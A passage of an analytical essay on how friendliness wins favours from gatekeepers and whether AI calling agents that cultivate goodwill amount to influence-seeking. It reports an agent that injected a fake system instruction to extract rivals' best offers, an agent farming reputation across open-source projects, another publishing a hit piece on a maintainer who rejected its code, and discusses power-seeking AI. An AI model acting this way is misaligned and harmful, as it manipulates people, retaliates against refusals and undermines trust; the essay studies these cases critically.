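China has a related tradition in guanxi, personal connections and the obligations that come with them. In *Gifts, Favors, and Banquets* (1994), the anthropologist Mayfair Yang described how people cultivated these connections through presents, meals and help, and how much skill it took to keep the exchange from looking like a purchase. Guanxi is not in itself improper. Families and business partners have it too, and much of it involves no official and breaks no rule.

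The sociologist Yanjie Bian used a 1988 survey in the city of Tianjin to study how people got jobs when the Chinese state still assigned many urban jobs. Jobseekers used their connections to influence the officials who controlled jobs, as well as to hear about vacancies. Many did not know the official and went through an intermediary who was close to both of them. They tended to get better jobs than people who directly approached an official they knew. An intermediary's relationship with an official could therefore benefit someone the official had never met.

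Researchers disagree about whether such practices fade as formal rules improve. Doug Guthrie interviewed managers in Shanghai in the 1990s, and many said that using connections to get round procedures was becoming less important as markets and laws developed. Yang replied that the practice had moved elsewhere, especially into dealings between businesses and officials. Managers also have a reason to tell a visiting researcher that they follow the rules. But both accounts, like the research on discretion, tie these favours to what officials control and how freely they can give it away.

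Favours of this kind also occur outside shortages and planned economies. Brady, Voorhees and Brusco (2012) studied "service sweethearting", in which frontline employees give unauthorised discounts or free goods to customers they know. A barista who doesn't charge a friend for the second coffee is sweethearting, unless the café allows it. The researchers surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of their customers. Sweethearting raised the firms' scores for satisfaction, loyalty and recommendations by up to 9%, but satisfaction with the particular employee accounted for the whole effect, so the customers were loyal to the person giving away the firm's goods.

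*Beyond chemistry*, a study of three fitness clubs in Barcelona, also suggests that strong rapport with a member of staff could weaken a customer's loyalty to the club, even when staff give nothing away. Many firms still encourage their staff to build rapport, and the favours they authorise may well be worth what they cost. When a favour is unauthorised, the firm pays for it but the employee gets the customer's gratitude.

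### Brokers at the Delhi licence office

Bian's go-betweens knew the jobseekers they helped, but at New Delhi's driving-licence offices, strangers could hire one. For *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) followed 822 men who wanted a licence and randomly assigned them to three groups. Men in the bonus group would receive 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical month's pay, if they got their permanent licence within 31 days of the temporary one, when the legal minimum was 30 days. The lesson group got free driving lessons at the start, and the comparison group just applied. Everyone who got a licence then took a surprise driving test, run by examiners who did not know which group each man was in.

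The table gives the main results. All rows except the first cover only men who obtained a licence.

| Outcome | Comparison | Bonus | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a licence | 37% | 65% | 45% |
| Days from temporary to permanent licence | 48 | 30 | 53 |
| Hired a broker | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| Failed the surprise test | 61% | 69% | 11% |

*Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007) compares men offered a bonus for getting a licence quickly, men given driving lessons, and a comparison group. Both the bonus and the lessons made men more likely to get a licence, but the lessons helped much less. Among men who actually tried to get a licence, the lesson group's advantage shrank to five percentage points, which could easily be chance. The bonus group was also more likely to get licences without knowing how to drive. The men who failed the driving test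 knew so little about cars that the examiner would not take them on the road.

The explanation lies with the brokers, whom Bertrand and colleagues call "agents" (I use "brokers" to avoid confusion with AI agents). In the comparison group, 94% of successful applicants without a broker took the official driving test, compared with 12% of those with one. The average successful applicant in that group spent 1,127 rupees on a licence that officially cost about 450. Most of the difference went to brokers, and only seven men in the whole study paid an official directly.

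Applicants who could drive also had reason to hire a broker. About a third of those who started without one and took the official test either failed or gave up and hired a broker. This proportion was nearly the same in all three groups, although the lesson group contained far better drivers. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that officials were failing people arbitrarily to push them towards the brokers.

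They then sent six actors to 224 brokers with different stories. Every broker approached by an actor who could not drive offered to get him a licence, at close to the normal price. Only half would help an actor who had no proof of address, and only 8% could get a licence sooner than the law allows. The researchers suggest that this is because an official's superiors can look for a missing document or compare two dates, but can't tell from a file whether someone knows how to drive.

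This is probably a case of bribery, and it contains no evidence that rapport had any effect. Nobody measured whether the officials liked the brokers. The researchers did not see money pass to officials, but in 81% of the conversations brokers told the actors that they would take care of the bribes. If money explains the officials' behaviour, we can't infer from the size of these effects what a charming caller could achieve. The arbitrary failures probably wouldn't occur at a clinic, where a scheduler earns nothing by making life hard for callers who lack a friendly agent.

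The broker's position does carry over. An applicant could pay a stranger to use the stranger's existing relationship with the office. The agent in version (c) of the clinic example offers its users something similar, but relies on goodwill instead of cash. The audit also indicates which rules are easiest to bend. A clinic manager can see from the records who joined the list first, but would find it much harder to show that a scheduler had marked a borderline case as urgent because she enjoyed a phone call. If favours go where checking is weakest, they will tend to affect the judgement of urgency, which is the part of the rule that matters most to patients.

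### Who gains and who pays

Whether rapport harms anyone depends largely on who owns what the gatekeeper gives away. Nadler's students bargained for themselves, and both sides gained. With blat, sweethearting and the Delhi brokers, the person asking gained and the gatekeeper often did too, through gratitude, a favour in return or probably money. Those harmed were outside the conversation: the shopper who found no meat, the café's owner, and pedestrians in Delhi.

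The Delhi applicants who had learned to drive lost out in a less obvious way, because the skill that should have earned them a licence made little difference at the test. A clinic could do the same to its patients without taking any money. If pleasant calls moved people up the list, carefully reporting every symptom would help a patient less, and the list would become a worse guide to who needs the doctor.

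Gatekeepers who would never steal from a stranger may still grant such favours, partly because they find it hard to picture the strangers who lose. Nadler and Shestowsky's *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other* describes an experiment in which Small and Loewenstein let some participants keep ten dollars and took the money back from others. Those who kept the money could share it with one of those who had lost it, chosen by drawing a number. Participants who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave more than those who drew it afterwards, although they never learned who the person was.

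If a number can do that, a name and a story may do more. The scheduler in version (b) knows whom the agent is calling for, and she has just spent several pleasant minutes on that patient's behalf. A businesslike caller would also give her some sense of the patient as a particular person, so the advantage does not come from rapport alone. The two patients who have waited longer are still only entries on her list, because neither has called.

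## What friendliness achieves when the caller is an AI agent

The research on rapport so far has involved humans on both sides of the conversation. A scheduler who hears "I'm an AI assistant" may not warm to a joke about the hold music, and may feel there is nobody on the line to like or owe a favor.

Since 2025, researchers have learned a good deal about friendly AI agents, mostly by having them negotiate with other AI agents. These negotiations are cheap enough to run hundreds of thousands of times. But AI agents don't have to get through a shift or answer to a manager as receptionists do, so the experiments are weaker evidence about receptionists than their size suggests.

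### Warm and cold agents in competition

The largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), was a contest in which 253 entrants wrote prompts, the instructions that tell a language model how to behave. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed mainly in their instructions. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a used chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The chair negotiation was only about price, but the other two covered several issues, so each side could concede something it cared little about in return for something it wanted more.

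The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt's warmth from 0 to 100, based on how much it emphasised being friendly, sympathetic and understanding. One researcher also rated a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with the model's scores. The researchers scored dominance, meaning firmness about one's own interests, separately because an agent can be both warm and firm.

Warm agents reached more deals than cold ones, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. In the two contract negotiations, warm agents also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, they got less for themselves than cold agents did.

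The scoring explains how both can be true. A failed contract negotiation was worth 500 points to each side. Suppose a blunt agent reaches a deal 60% of the time and averages 2,400 points per deal, while a warm agent reaches one 70% of the time and averages 2,300. The blunt agent's overall average is 1,640 points and the warm agent's is 1,760, although the warm agent accepts worse terms. (These agents are invented, but the real ones reached deals at about these rates.)

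A favour from a gatekeeper, such as an earlier appointment, is like better terms in a deal. If the same pattern held on the phone, people would hang up on a friendly agent less often than on a blunt one, but the friendly agent wouldn't get an earlier appointment than a blunt agent that stayed on the line.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent, "Therapist 2.0", that was prompted to build rapport above all else and then use whatever it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well on nearly every measure. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to be ruthless and ignore fairness, and it did badly because other agents kept walking away.

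The competition can't show that warmth caused these results, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The main analysis controlled for dominance but nothing else about the prompt. Entrants also seem to have become less confident in warmth. After seeing how the first versions performed in the practice round, the 157 who also entered the final made their agents colder and more dominant on average.

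In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. At the clinic, the patient has poor alternatives, so a caller has more reason to be pleasant to the scheduler than the scheduler has to be pleasant back. A restaurant with empty tables has poor alternatives itself, so it will probably take a booking from an agent that makes no effort to be friendly.

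### What the satisfaction ratings can tell us about people

The satisfaction ratings in the competition came from language models, which filled in a questionnaire written for people. Vaccaro and colleagues also invited people to negotiate against the agents and fill in the same questionnaire, to see whether people's ratings would be similar. When they first published, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. The correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.54, which means the AI ratings account for about 29% of the variation in the human ones.

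That is decent evidence that a model's rating can roughly stand in for how people feel about a negotiation. It is much weaker evidence that warmth made the difference, since people and models may both give higher ratings when the price is good. It also doesn't show whether people give more away to an agent they like, since someone can enjoy a conversation and still say no. There were also too few negotiations with humans. The researchers wanted at least 100 per agent for a reliable ranking, and 1,550 spread over nearly 200 agents would be about eight each.

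A later version of the paper includes the practice round, which brings the totals to 278 entrants and 180,098 negotiations. It replaces the human part of the competition with a comparison using transcripts from a separate study, in which people had negotiated with either a person or an AI. A language model read each transcript and predicted how the human participant had rated it. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.576, across 228 ratings. The transcripts included what the participant had agreed to, so this result has the same weakness as the earlier one. The researchers argue that the patterns among AI agents probably reflect how people would react, but they also list as a limitation that their work considers only negotiations between AIs.

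Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that all of these negotiations were single encounters. They expect that warmth could matter more, or differently, once agents can remember earlier meetings, but they didn't test it. This limitation bears on version (c) of the clinic example, in which the agent keeps notes on the scheduler.

### Cheerful and angry buyers

Unlike the competition, *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) controlled the agents' manner directly. The researchers told buyer and seller agents to act out one of five emotions, or gave them no emotional instruction, and had them haggle over 350 real products. They repeated this with five language models. The table gives the averages by the buyer's emotion. The discounts cover only negotiations that ended in a sale.

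| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a sale | Average discount from retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Surprised | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The sales figures are low throughout because half the negotiations were designed with the buyer's budget below the lowest price the seller could accept. A sale in those negotiations would have meant that the buyer or the seller broke its instructions.

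This is weaker evidence for cheerfulness than it first appears. Buyers in this experiment decided whether to accept, so their emotions mainly changed their own willingness to say yes. Angry buyers rejected the offer 87% of the time, even though sellers lowered their prices faster for them than for happy buyers.

The relevant question for a gatekeeper is how one side's manner affects the other side's decision. The seller's emotion comes closer to testing this, because the buyer had the final say. Buyers accepted 6% of the time when the seller was angry and 18% when the seller was surprised, a much narrower range. Even this difference may not be due to manner alone, because an angry seller may also have offered worse prices.

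Comparing happy buyers with neutral ones is useful because a favour is defined relative to what a neutral caller would get. Happy buyers made nearly twice as many purchases as neutral buyers, but their discount was only one and a half percentage points larger, and the neutral buyers' discount varied by more than that between models. As in the competition, friendliness was associated with more agreements but made little difference to the terms.

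### Why an AI counterpart is a poor stand-in for a receptionist

Language models may be easier to agree with than people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips for real money in groups of three, then gave language models the same games. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and the models 62%. The models made generous offers, which other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often.

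No game in that study mixed people with models, so the study cannot show how a person would respond to a model's offers. But it gives a reason to distrust deal rates from experiments in which every counterpart is a model that tends to accept offers.

Models also fall for tricks that a person, such as a dental receptionist, would probably notice. One successful agent in the competition sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and promised that the agent wouldn't see the answer. Many opponents complied.

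The models in these experiments are also old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the agents that now phone businesses run on far more capable models. Newer models may be better at using charm, resisting it, or both.

### Rapport in a game of broken promises

Whether language models are good at building rapport is a separate question. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studies a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private between moves and can't enforce promises, so a player who can win trust has an advantage.

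The researchers used a language model to label the messages in 4,000 games between people for eight tactics, including discussing moves, paying compliments and building rapport. Players who built rapport tended to gain more territory that year, with a correlation of 0.20. Only discussing moves had a higher correlation, at 0.24. When the researchers controlled for how much each player wrote and for the other tactics, these two tactics still had the strongest positive associations with success, while reassuring the other player had a negative one. The data are observational, and winning players find it easier to make friends, so some of the association may run the other way.

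Li and colleagues then had three fairly small open models write replies at 1,000 points in these games. They found that the models built less rapport than people did. The models produced stock lines about continuing to work together, while people teased, joked, apologised and admitted doubts. This judgement came from comparing examples, and nobody played out the games to see whether the stiffness led to worse results.

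This limit also doesn't look permanent. After the researchers trained the same models on 18,420 messages from successful human players, the models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies moved noticeably closer to the human pattern. A company could presumably train its calling agent on recorded phone calls to make it chat like a popular regular.

### Small talk from a machine

In *Relational Agents* (2001), Timothy Bickmore and Justine Cassell described Rea, an animated estate agent that interviewed people about the home they wanted. One version of Rea asked only about housing, while the other also made small talk before raising awkward subjects such as money. Small talk increased trust among extroverted participants but made little difference to introverted ones.

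Rea was clearly not human, so at least some people can respond to friendliness that they know comes from software. The split between extroverts and introverts also fits Zacka's view that gatekeepers differ in how they perceive the same caller. But trusting an estate agent with your own budget is very different from giving a caller something that belongs to someone else.

In a more recent experiment, reported in Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the pairs that reached a deal, each person then talked privately with a language model, which asked what they cared about most and proposed a better agreement to both sides. The new agreement took effect only if both accepted it, and 87% did. Participants who talked with the model were also more satisfied with the final agreement,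 by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale.

The model in that study worked for both sides, with nothing to gain for itself or a user. Its proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the two people had not thought of. This supports the idea that an AI can get people to agree by finding out what they need and offering it, as the agent in version (a) does when it tells the scheduler that its user can come at an hour's notice. It isn't evidence of what people would do for an AI that was merely nice to them.

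### What changes when people know

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known field experiment on AI callers, in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't say what it was, it sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a chatbot. Customers who knew were curt and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

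Sales calls are a harsh test, because most people would like an excuse to end one. The customers were also deciding about their own money, and the chatbot was from 2019 and delivered a highly structured pitch. Even so, Luo and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only what people knew, which makes this strong evidence that disclosure can matter more than anything the caller says. They also found that disclosing late in the call did less damage, which would tempt a company to wait until the customer has warmed to a caller they think is human.

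Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar effect on cooperation in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019). They had people play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. The software was better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, as long as they believed it was human. When they knew it was software, the advantage disappeared, and many rounds of good behaviour did not restore it. If schedulers are like these players, this is a problem for the agent in version (c), which relies on goodwill building up from one call to the next.

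Newer language models are much better at sounding sympathetic, but the AI label still makes their sympathy less effective. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues found that people who had described a difficult situation felt more heard by replies that an AI had written than by replies from other people. But they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, whoever had actually written it. If the scheduler reacts the same way, the agent's sympathy about her difficult morning could be better worded than a human caller's and still mean less to her.

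People do not always mind talking to an AI, though. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Some had an interview with a human recruiter, some had one with an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Of this last group, 78% picked the AI. Human recruiters made the final decisions, and they were 12% more likely to offer jobs to applicants the AI had interviewed. These applicants had a strong reason to stay on the line, which a busy receptionist lacks. But the result suggests that being honest about using an AI does not always lead to the 80% fall in Luo's experiment. How people react seems to depend on what the AI wants from them, what they can get from it, and perhaps how used to it they are.

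For calls to gatekeepers, the disclosed condition is the relevant one, at least where agents follow rules like Google's. Rapport can help a caller through liking, obligation and trust in facts, and disclosure probably affects each differently. Liking may survive but weaken, as it did for Rea's extroverts. Obligation seems less likely to last, because it is odd to owe software a favour, though the scheduler might feel that she owes one to the agent's user. Disclosure could raise or lower trust in the facts the caller gives. Luo's customers considered the chatbot less knowledgeable once they knew what it was, but a scheduler might reasonably believe that an AI reading from a patient's records has the date right.

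These are guesses, because the experiments above measured deals between models, satisfaction, trust, purchases and cooperation in games, not favours that human gatekeepers granted to AI agents. None had a friendly AI and a businesslike one phone real service staff with the same request to see which got the earlier slot. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes to vary agents' warmth and dominance in small steps, including in negotiations with people. That would be a start, but until someone runs a similar test with gatekeepers, any figure for how far a friendly AI can move its user up a waiting list is speculation.

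### An applicant's AI calls a recruiter

Accounts from people who answer these calls are beginning to appear, and one shows how an agent can get what it asks for and still leave its user worse off. *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다* ("Something that isn't a person phoned our company"; Kim, December 2026) reports a post by a recruiter on Remember, a South Korean online community for office workers. The recruiter had texted interview details to successful applicants in the morning. That afternoon a caller said it was an applicant's AI assistant and asked whether the interview could be moved.

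The recruiter was flustered but said that it could. The AI said it would tell the applicant and ended the call. The recruiter later wrote that the voice had sounded fairly human, but that an applicant who couldn't be bothered to make one phone call to a prospective employer seemed insincere. The applicant had made a bad impression before the interview.

Some other users of the site said recruiters would have to get used to AI callers, or that the applicant might be the sort of person who uses AI well. Others doubted that someone who wouldn't phone the company would work hard for it. One user described an AI caller that kept asking its question after being told that, for privacy reasons, the applicant had to call personally. Another said such callers sounded like a recording and gave replies that didn't follow from what they had just heard.

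This is one anonymous post, and we don't know whether the applicant got the job. The recruiter also complained that the AI had just recited its message, so a more attentive caller might have done somewhat better. But the recruiter objected mainly to the applicant using an AI at all, and friendliness would not have changed that. A job application is also an unusual case, since the recruiter, unlike a garage booking an oil change, is judging the caller's effort and sincerity as well as arranging a time.

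The downside would also have been hard to see from the applicant's side, because the agent had asked whether the interview could be moved and was told it could.

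## When winning goodwill becomes influence-seeking

A caller who tells a clinic that the patient's pain has got worse is trying to influence the scheduler, and so is a caller who jokes about the hold music. Nobody could do business over the phone without this kind of influence. Influence-seeking is a narrower charge, that the agent comes away able to affect the scheduler's later decisions beyond what its present task needs.

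### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from writing about much bigger dangers than an unfair waiting list. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it for patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Christiano feared that training AI systems could produce such patterns by accident. Developers try many variations of a system and keep those that score well on some measure. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because developers keep and use systems that do. A high score therefore can't show whether a system does the job for its own sake or to gain influence.

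Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes it more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence successfully. Christiano also expected influence-seeking systems to make themselves useful at first, look harmless and try to help people feel happy. If so, an agent's pleasant phone manner is very weak evidence of whether it is seeking influence.

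The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related argument about power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He uses "power" to mean anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, and he worries about AI systems that gain or keep it in ways their designers did not intend. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premise as the claim that some capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power to achieve them. Even an agent that cares only about getting appointments would have a reason to befriend schedulers, because a friendly scheduler is useful for almost any appointment.

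Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a narrower category, the "deployment influence seeker", which is an AI that wants to be selected for use as an end in itself. An agent could regularly build rapport with receptionists without having that motive.

Using "influence-seeking" to describe phone calls also risks making them sound as alarming as the behavior Christiano meant. A commenter on his essay complained that a news article had taken it to be about social influence, such as a start-up founder winning over investors. The commenter understood Christiano to mean systems that survive because they increase their own power and numbers. Winning a receptionist's goodwill is at most a small, early instance of that.

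The definition used here is based on what an agent does, regardless of its motives. The agent in version (c) of the clinic example, which keeps notes on the scheduler and uses them for other patients, may have no motives. It may keep the notes only because a product manager at the company that made it switched on a memory feature. Either way, the agent can influence the scheduler's later decisions.

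### The competence argument

Many people would say that an agent with a winning manner is just good at its job. Their argument goes like this:

1. A good representative gets its user whatever the gatekeeper may properly grant.
2. Human assistants do this partly by being friendly, and people praise them for it.
3. An AI agent does not differ from a human assistant in any way that matters here.

It follows that an AI agent that wins better treatment through friendliness deserves the same praise.

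The word "properly" limits this justification to favours within the scheduler's leeway, which excludes the Thursday appointment in version (b). A duty to get the user what the gatekeeper may grant today also doesn't imply a duty to build up goodwill for next month.

Praise for human assistants usually comes from the boss who got the early appointment. The patients who waited longer might describe the assistant differently, much as Ledeneva's Russians called their own dealings friendship and other people's "blat". People also stop approving when being pleasant to someone who controls scarce things turns into cultivating a lasting relationship with them. Many public bodies move officials between posts so that they don't grow too close to the people they deal with, and many companies limit the gifts their buyers may accept from suppliers.

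### Is an AI agent just another assistant?

The hardest claim to defend is that an AI agent is relevantly like a human assistant, most obviously because of scale. A secretary has time to get to know perhaps a few dozen receptionists, and charming them takes time away from other work. An agent can be charming on every call with almost no extra time or resources.

Courtesy stays harmless when repeated, and receptionists who now take a million curt calls would be better off with a million pleasant ones. The argument that repetition does no harm is less convincing for favours, because people tolerated the secretary's habit partly because it was rare. A clinic's waiting list still works tolerably well if one caller in fifty charms their way up it, but not if half do.

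Another difference is that a secretary forgets things and takes the friendship along when changing jobs, while an agent's notes can last as long as the company that stores them. But sales staff have kept notes on their customers' birthdays and children for decades, first on cards and then in software. An agent that forgot everything would also be a nuisance, since the scheduler would have to explain the clinic's procedure on every call.

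It helps to separate notes about the work from notes about the person. A note that most cancellations come in before nine on Mondays is about the clinic, but a note about the daughter's exams is about the scheduler's own life. The scheduler remembers dozens of callers vaguely and probably expected this one to half forget the conversation too, but the agent has a perfect record of what she said.

In version (c), that record also helps people she has never heard of, because one system makes calls on behalf of all of them. This is not entirely new either, since estate agents and solicitors bring their existing relationships to each new client, and clients hire them partly for that reason.

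But those relationships can rest on accuracy as well as affection, as they probably did for the lawyers who settled sooner with familiar opponents. A scheduler who has found an app's medical facts correct on fifty calls has good reason to believe them on the next call, whoever the patient is, but having enjoyed its jokes gives her no such reason. Different users of an agent can reasonably share its reputation for accuracy, but benefiting from the affection it has won looks more like hiring a broker at the Delhi licence office. Even that reputation warrants some caution, since the company can replace the underlying model overnight and the voice on the phone may sound the same.

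An AI agent's developer can have a commercial reason to build goodwill with gatekeepers, whether or not any user asked for it. A secretary normally works for the person she represents, but an AI agent acts for a user while its developer decides what it remembers. If a developer's agents have won the goodwill of every scheduler in a city, a user who moves to a rival app loses that goodwill, which gives users a reason to stay.

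Recruitment agencies have similarly divided interests, which contracts and regulators mostly keep in check. A calling product also depends on businesses continuing to take its calls, so its developer has a reason to behave well. But a contract can't protect users from an arrangement they don't know about. The accounts of Google's and Meta's products don't mention any such store of goodwill, so this argument rests only on incentives.

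A human assistant also has a reputation to protect. A secretary who lies to a clinic may have to phone the same scheduler next week under the same name, and that risk keeps most attempts at charm roughly honest. A person running an AI agent can rename it in a minute, so a bad reputation need not follow it. The person it represents may still suffer, as the South Korean applicant did by making a bad impression when an AI phoned a recruiter on the applicant's behalf. Some software maintainers have also found that agents don't take refusal better than people do, even though an agent has no pride to injure.

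These differences count against goodwill that builds up, carries over from one user to another or is hidden, but they give an agent no reason to be cold on the phone. The competence argument therefore supports ordinary friendliness when the agent wants something the gatekeeper is allowed to grant, but it doesn't support version (c).

### Four tests

The same differences suggest four questions about any goodwill that an agent wins:

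- Does it exceed what the task needs?
- Does it outlast the task?
- Who can draw on it?
- Would the user and the gatekeeper know of it?

"What the task needs" is better read as what the gatekeeper needs in order to hear the request and decide it properly. If the task is to get the user seen this week by any means, anything that works would pass the test, including the charm in version (b). The gatekeeper has to stay on the line, understand what the caller wants, and take the facts seriously enough to write them down. Some warmth probably helps with this, as the deal rates in Vaccaro's competition suggest. Warmth exceeds what the task needs when it continues after she has all she needs to decide.

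The table applies the questions to the three versions of the clinic call.

| Question | (a) Facts and thanks | (b) Charm on one call | (c) Charm, notes and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the task needs? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outlasts the task? | Hardly | Perhaps, if the scheduler remembers the call | Yes, by design |
| Who can draw on it? | This user | This user | Every user of the app, and its developer |
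| Would both people know? | Yes | Mostly | No |

Version (b) looks less like influence-seeking than one might expect. The agent overdid the charm, but it kept nothing for later use and acted for only one person. The scheduler knew that an AI was making conversation with her, though she may not have realised that it tells everyone they are the first helpful person it has spoken to all day. Version (b) is wrong mainly because two other patients lost their turn, and perhaps also because the compliment was manipulative. An agent can commit both faults without seeking influence.

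Lasting goodwill can be acceptable. Suppose a patient needs physiotherapy every week for a year, and the same agent books every session. The scheduler will get used to the agent and may come to like it, just as she might come to like the patient. There is little to object to here, because the task itself lasts a year and the goodwill belongs to one patient. If the agent then uses that goodwill to get the patient's brother a first appointment, someone other than the patient is drawing on it, even if the agent's manner hasn't changed.

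One way to answer the question about knowledge is to imagine the agent reading its notes aloud to the scheduler. She would probably be pleased to hear "wants the date of birth before the name", but less pleased to hear "daughter has exams in June, warms up when asked about them", even though that note is accurate and not unkind. Openness doesn't resolve every concern, because an agent that announced it was collecting her goodwill on behalf of a million users would still be doing so.

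### When trust is supposed to build up

The tests are harder to apply to open-source software, where the work depends partly on lasting goodwill. Newcomers typically start by proposing small fixes through pull requests. Maintainers come to trust those who do good work, and eventually let some of them change the code directly. A rule against goodwill that outlasts the task would stop projects from recruiting this way.

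This trust matters because other programs include code from these projects, so one harmful change can reach people who have never heard of the project it came from. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who works for the security company Socket and maintains the PouchDB database, got an email from "Kai Gritun". According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the sender described itself as an autonomous AI agent, mentioned that another project had merged at least six of its pull requests, and said it was looking for "high-impact" projects to contribute to. Socket found that the agent had sent 103 pull requests to 95 code repositories in two weeks, and had then sent emails offering paid work.

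Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that such an agent, or whoever runs it, could later use the trust it had gained to carry out supply-chain attacks.

There is an innocent explanation: human programmers also contribute to open-source projects to build a portfolio they can mention when looking for paid work, and few people object. But a portfolio impresses maintainers partly because it takes effort. Someone who has spent months fixing dull problems in a project probably cares about it and will probably still be around next year. An agent that sends seven pull requests a day, rarely more than one to the same project, doesn't give maintainers that assurance, even if every fix is correct.

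Kai Gritun's results on these tests are mixed. The agent tried to contribute to 95 projects, far more than it needed to fix any particular user's problem, and it used its record at one project to introduce itself at another. Whoever controlled the account could draw on that record, and a maintainer had no easy way to know who that was. The agent did disclose in its email to Lawson that it was an AI, but maintainers who saw only the pull requests may not have known.

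Socket's worry has a human precedent in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes to its sole, overworked maintainer, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and needed more help. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing new releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given whoever was behind it access to many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it by chance while investigating slightly slower logins. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new releases.

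Until then Jia Tan had looked like an ideal volunteer. The maintainer's trust exceeded what any single fix needed and outlasted each one, but that is true of every honest person who ends up helping to run a project. The difference was in who could use that trust and what the maintainer knew about them, and he had no practical way to find out. The four tests are therefore more useful for explaining what is wrong with a case than for detecting one. A developer can answer them from its agent's design and logs, but a gatekeeper often can't.

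Gaining control of XZ Utils took more than two years of patient work. Agents could court hundreds of projects at once, so scale is a more serious objection in open source than at a restaurant. Socket's account doesn't show that Kai Gritun's operator planned to take over a project, but to a maintainer the early stages of a takeover would look much the same.

Maintainers are responding by restricting outside contributions. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that some projects, including Flue and tldraw, now refuse pull requests from outside contributors, partly because AI usually writes them, and that the maintainers use their own agents instead. Vercel's AI SDK, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports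 that Rust, Godot and curl have also tightened their rules as AI-generated code strains maintainers.

Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits deal with the number of poor submissions but not the problem of trust. The malicious releases of XZ Utils, and those in the later Shai-Hulud worm attack, came from accounts that were already trusted. Chiang thinks projects lack reviewers and proper control over permissions. The limits might make reputation farming more attractive, because a trusted account is worth more when others can't submit anything. They may also prevent a human beginner from submitting a good fix.

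### When an agent is refused

Winning trust takes time, and two agents in 2026 tried to put pressure on maintainers instead.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February an account belonging to an agent called MJ Rathbun sent a pull request for a minor speed improvement, in response to an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

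Shambaugh called it an attempt to damage his reputation. In a passage quoted by the blog jmason.ie (2026), he expected a person who found the post to be confused, but hoped they would ask him about it or look up what had happened. He was less sure how another AI agent would interpret it. Soon afterwards, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never said. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the site admitted an AI had fabricated them.

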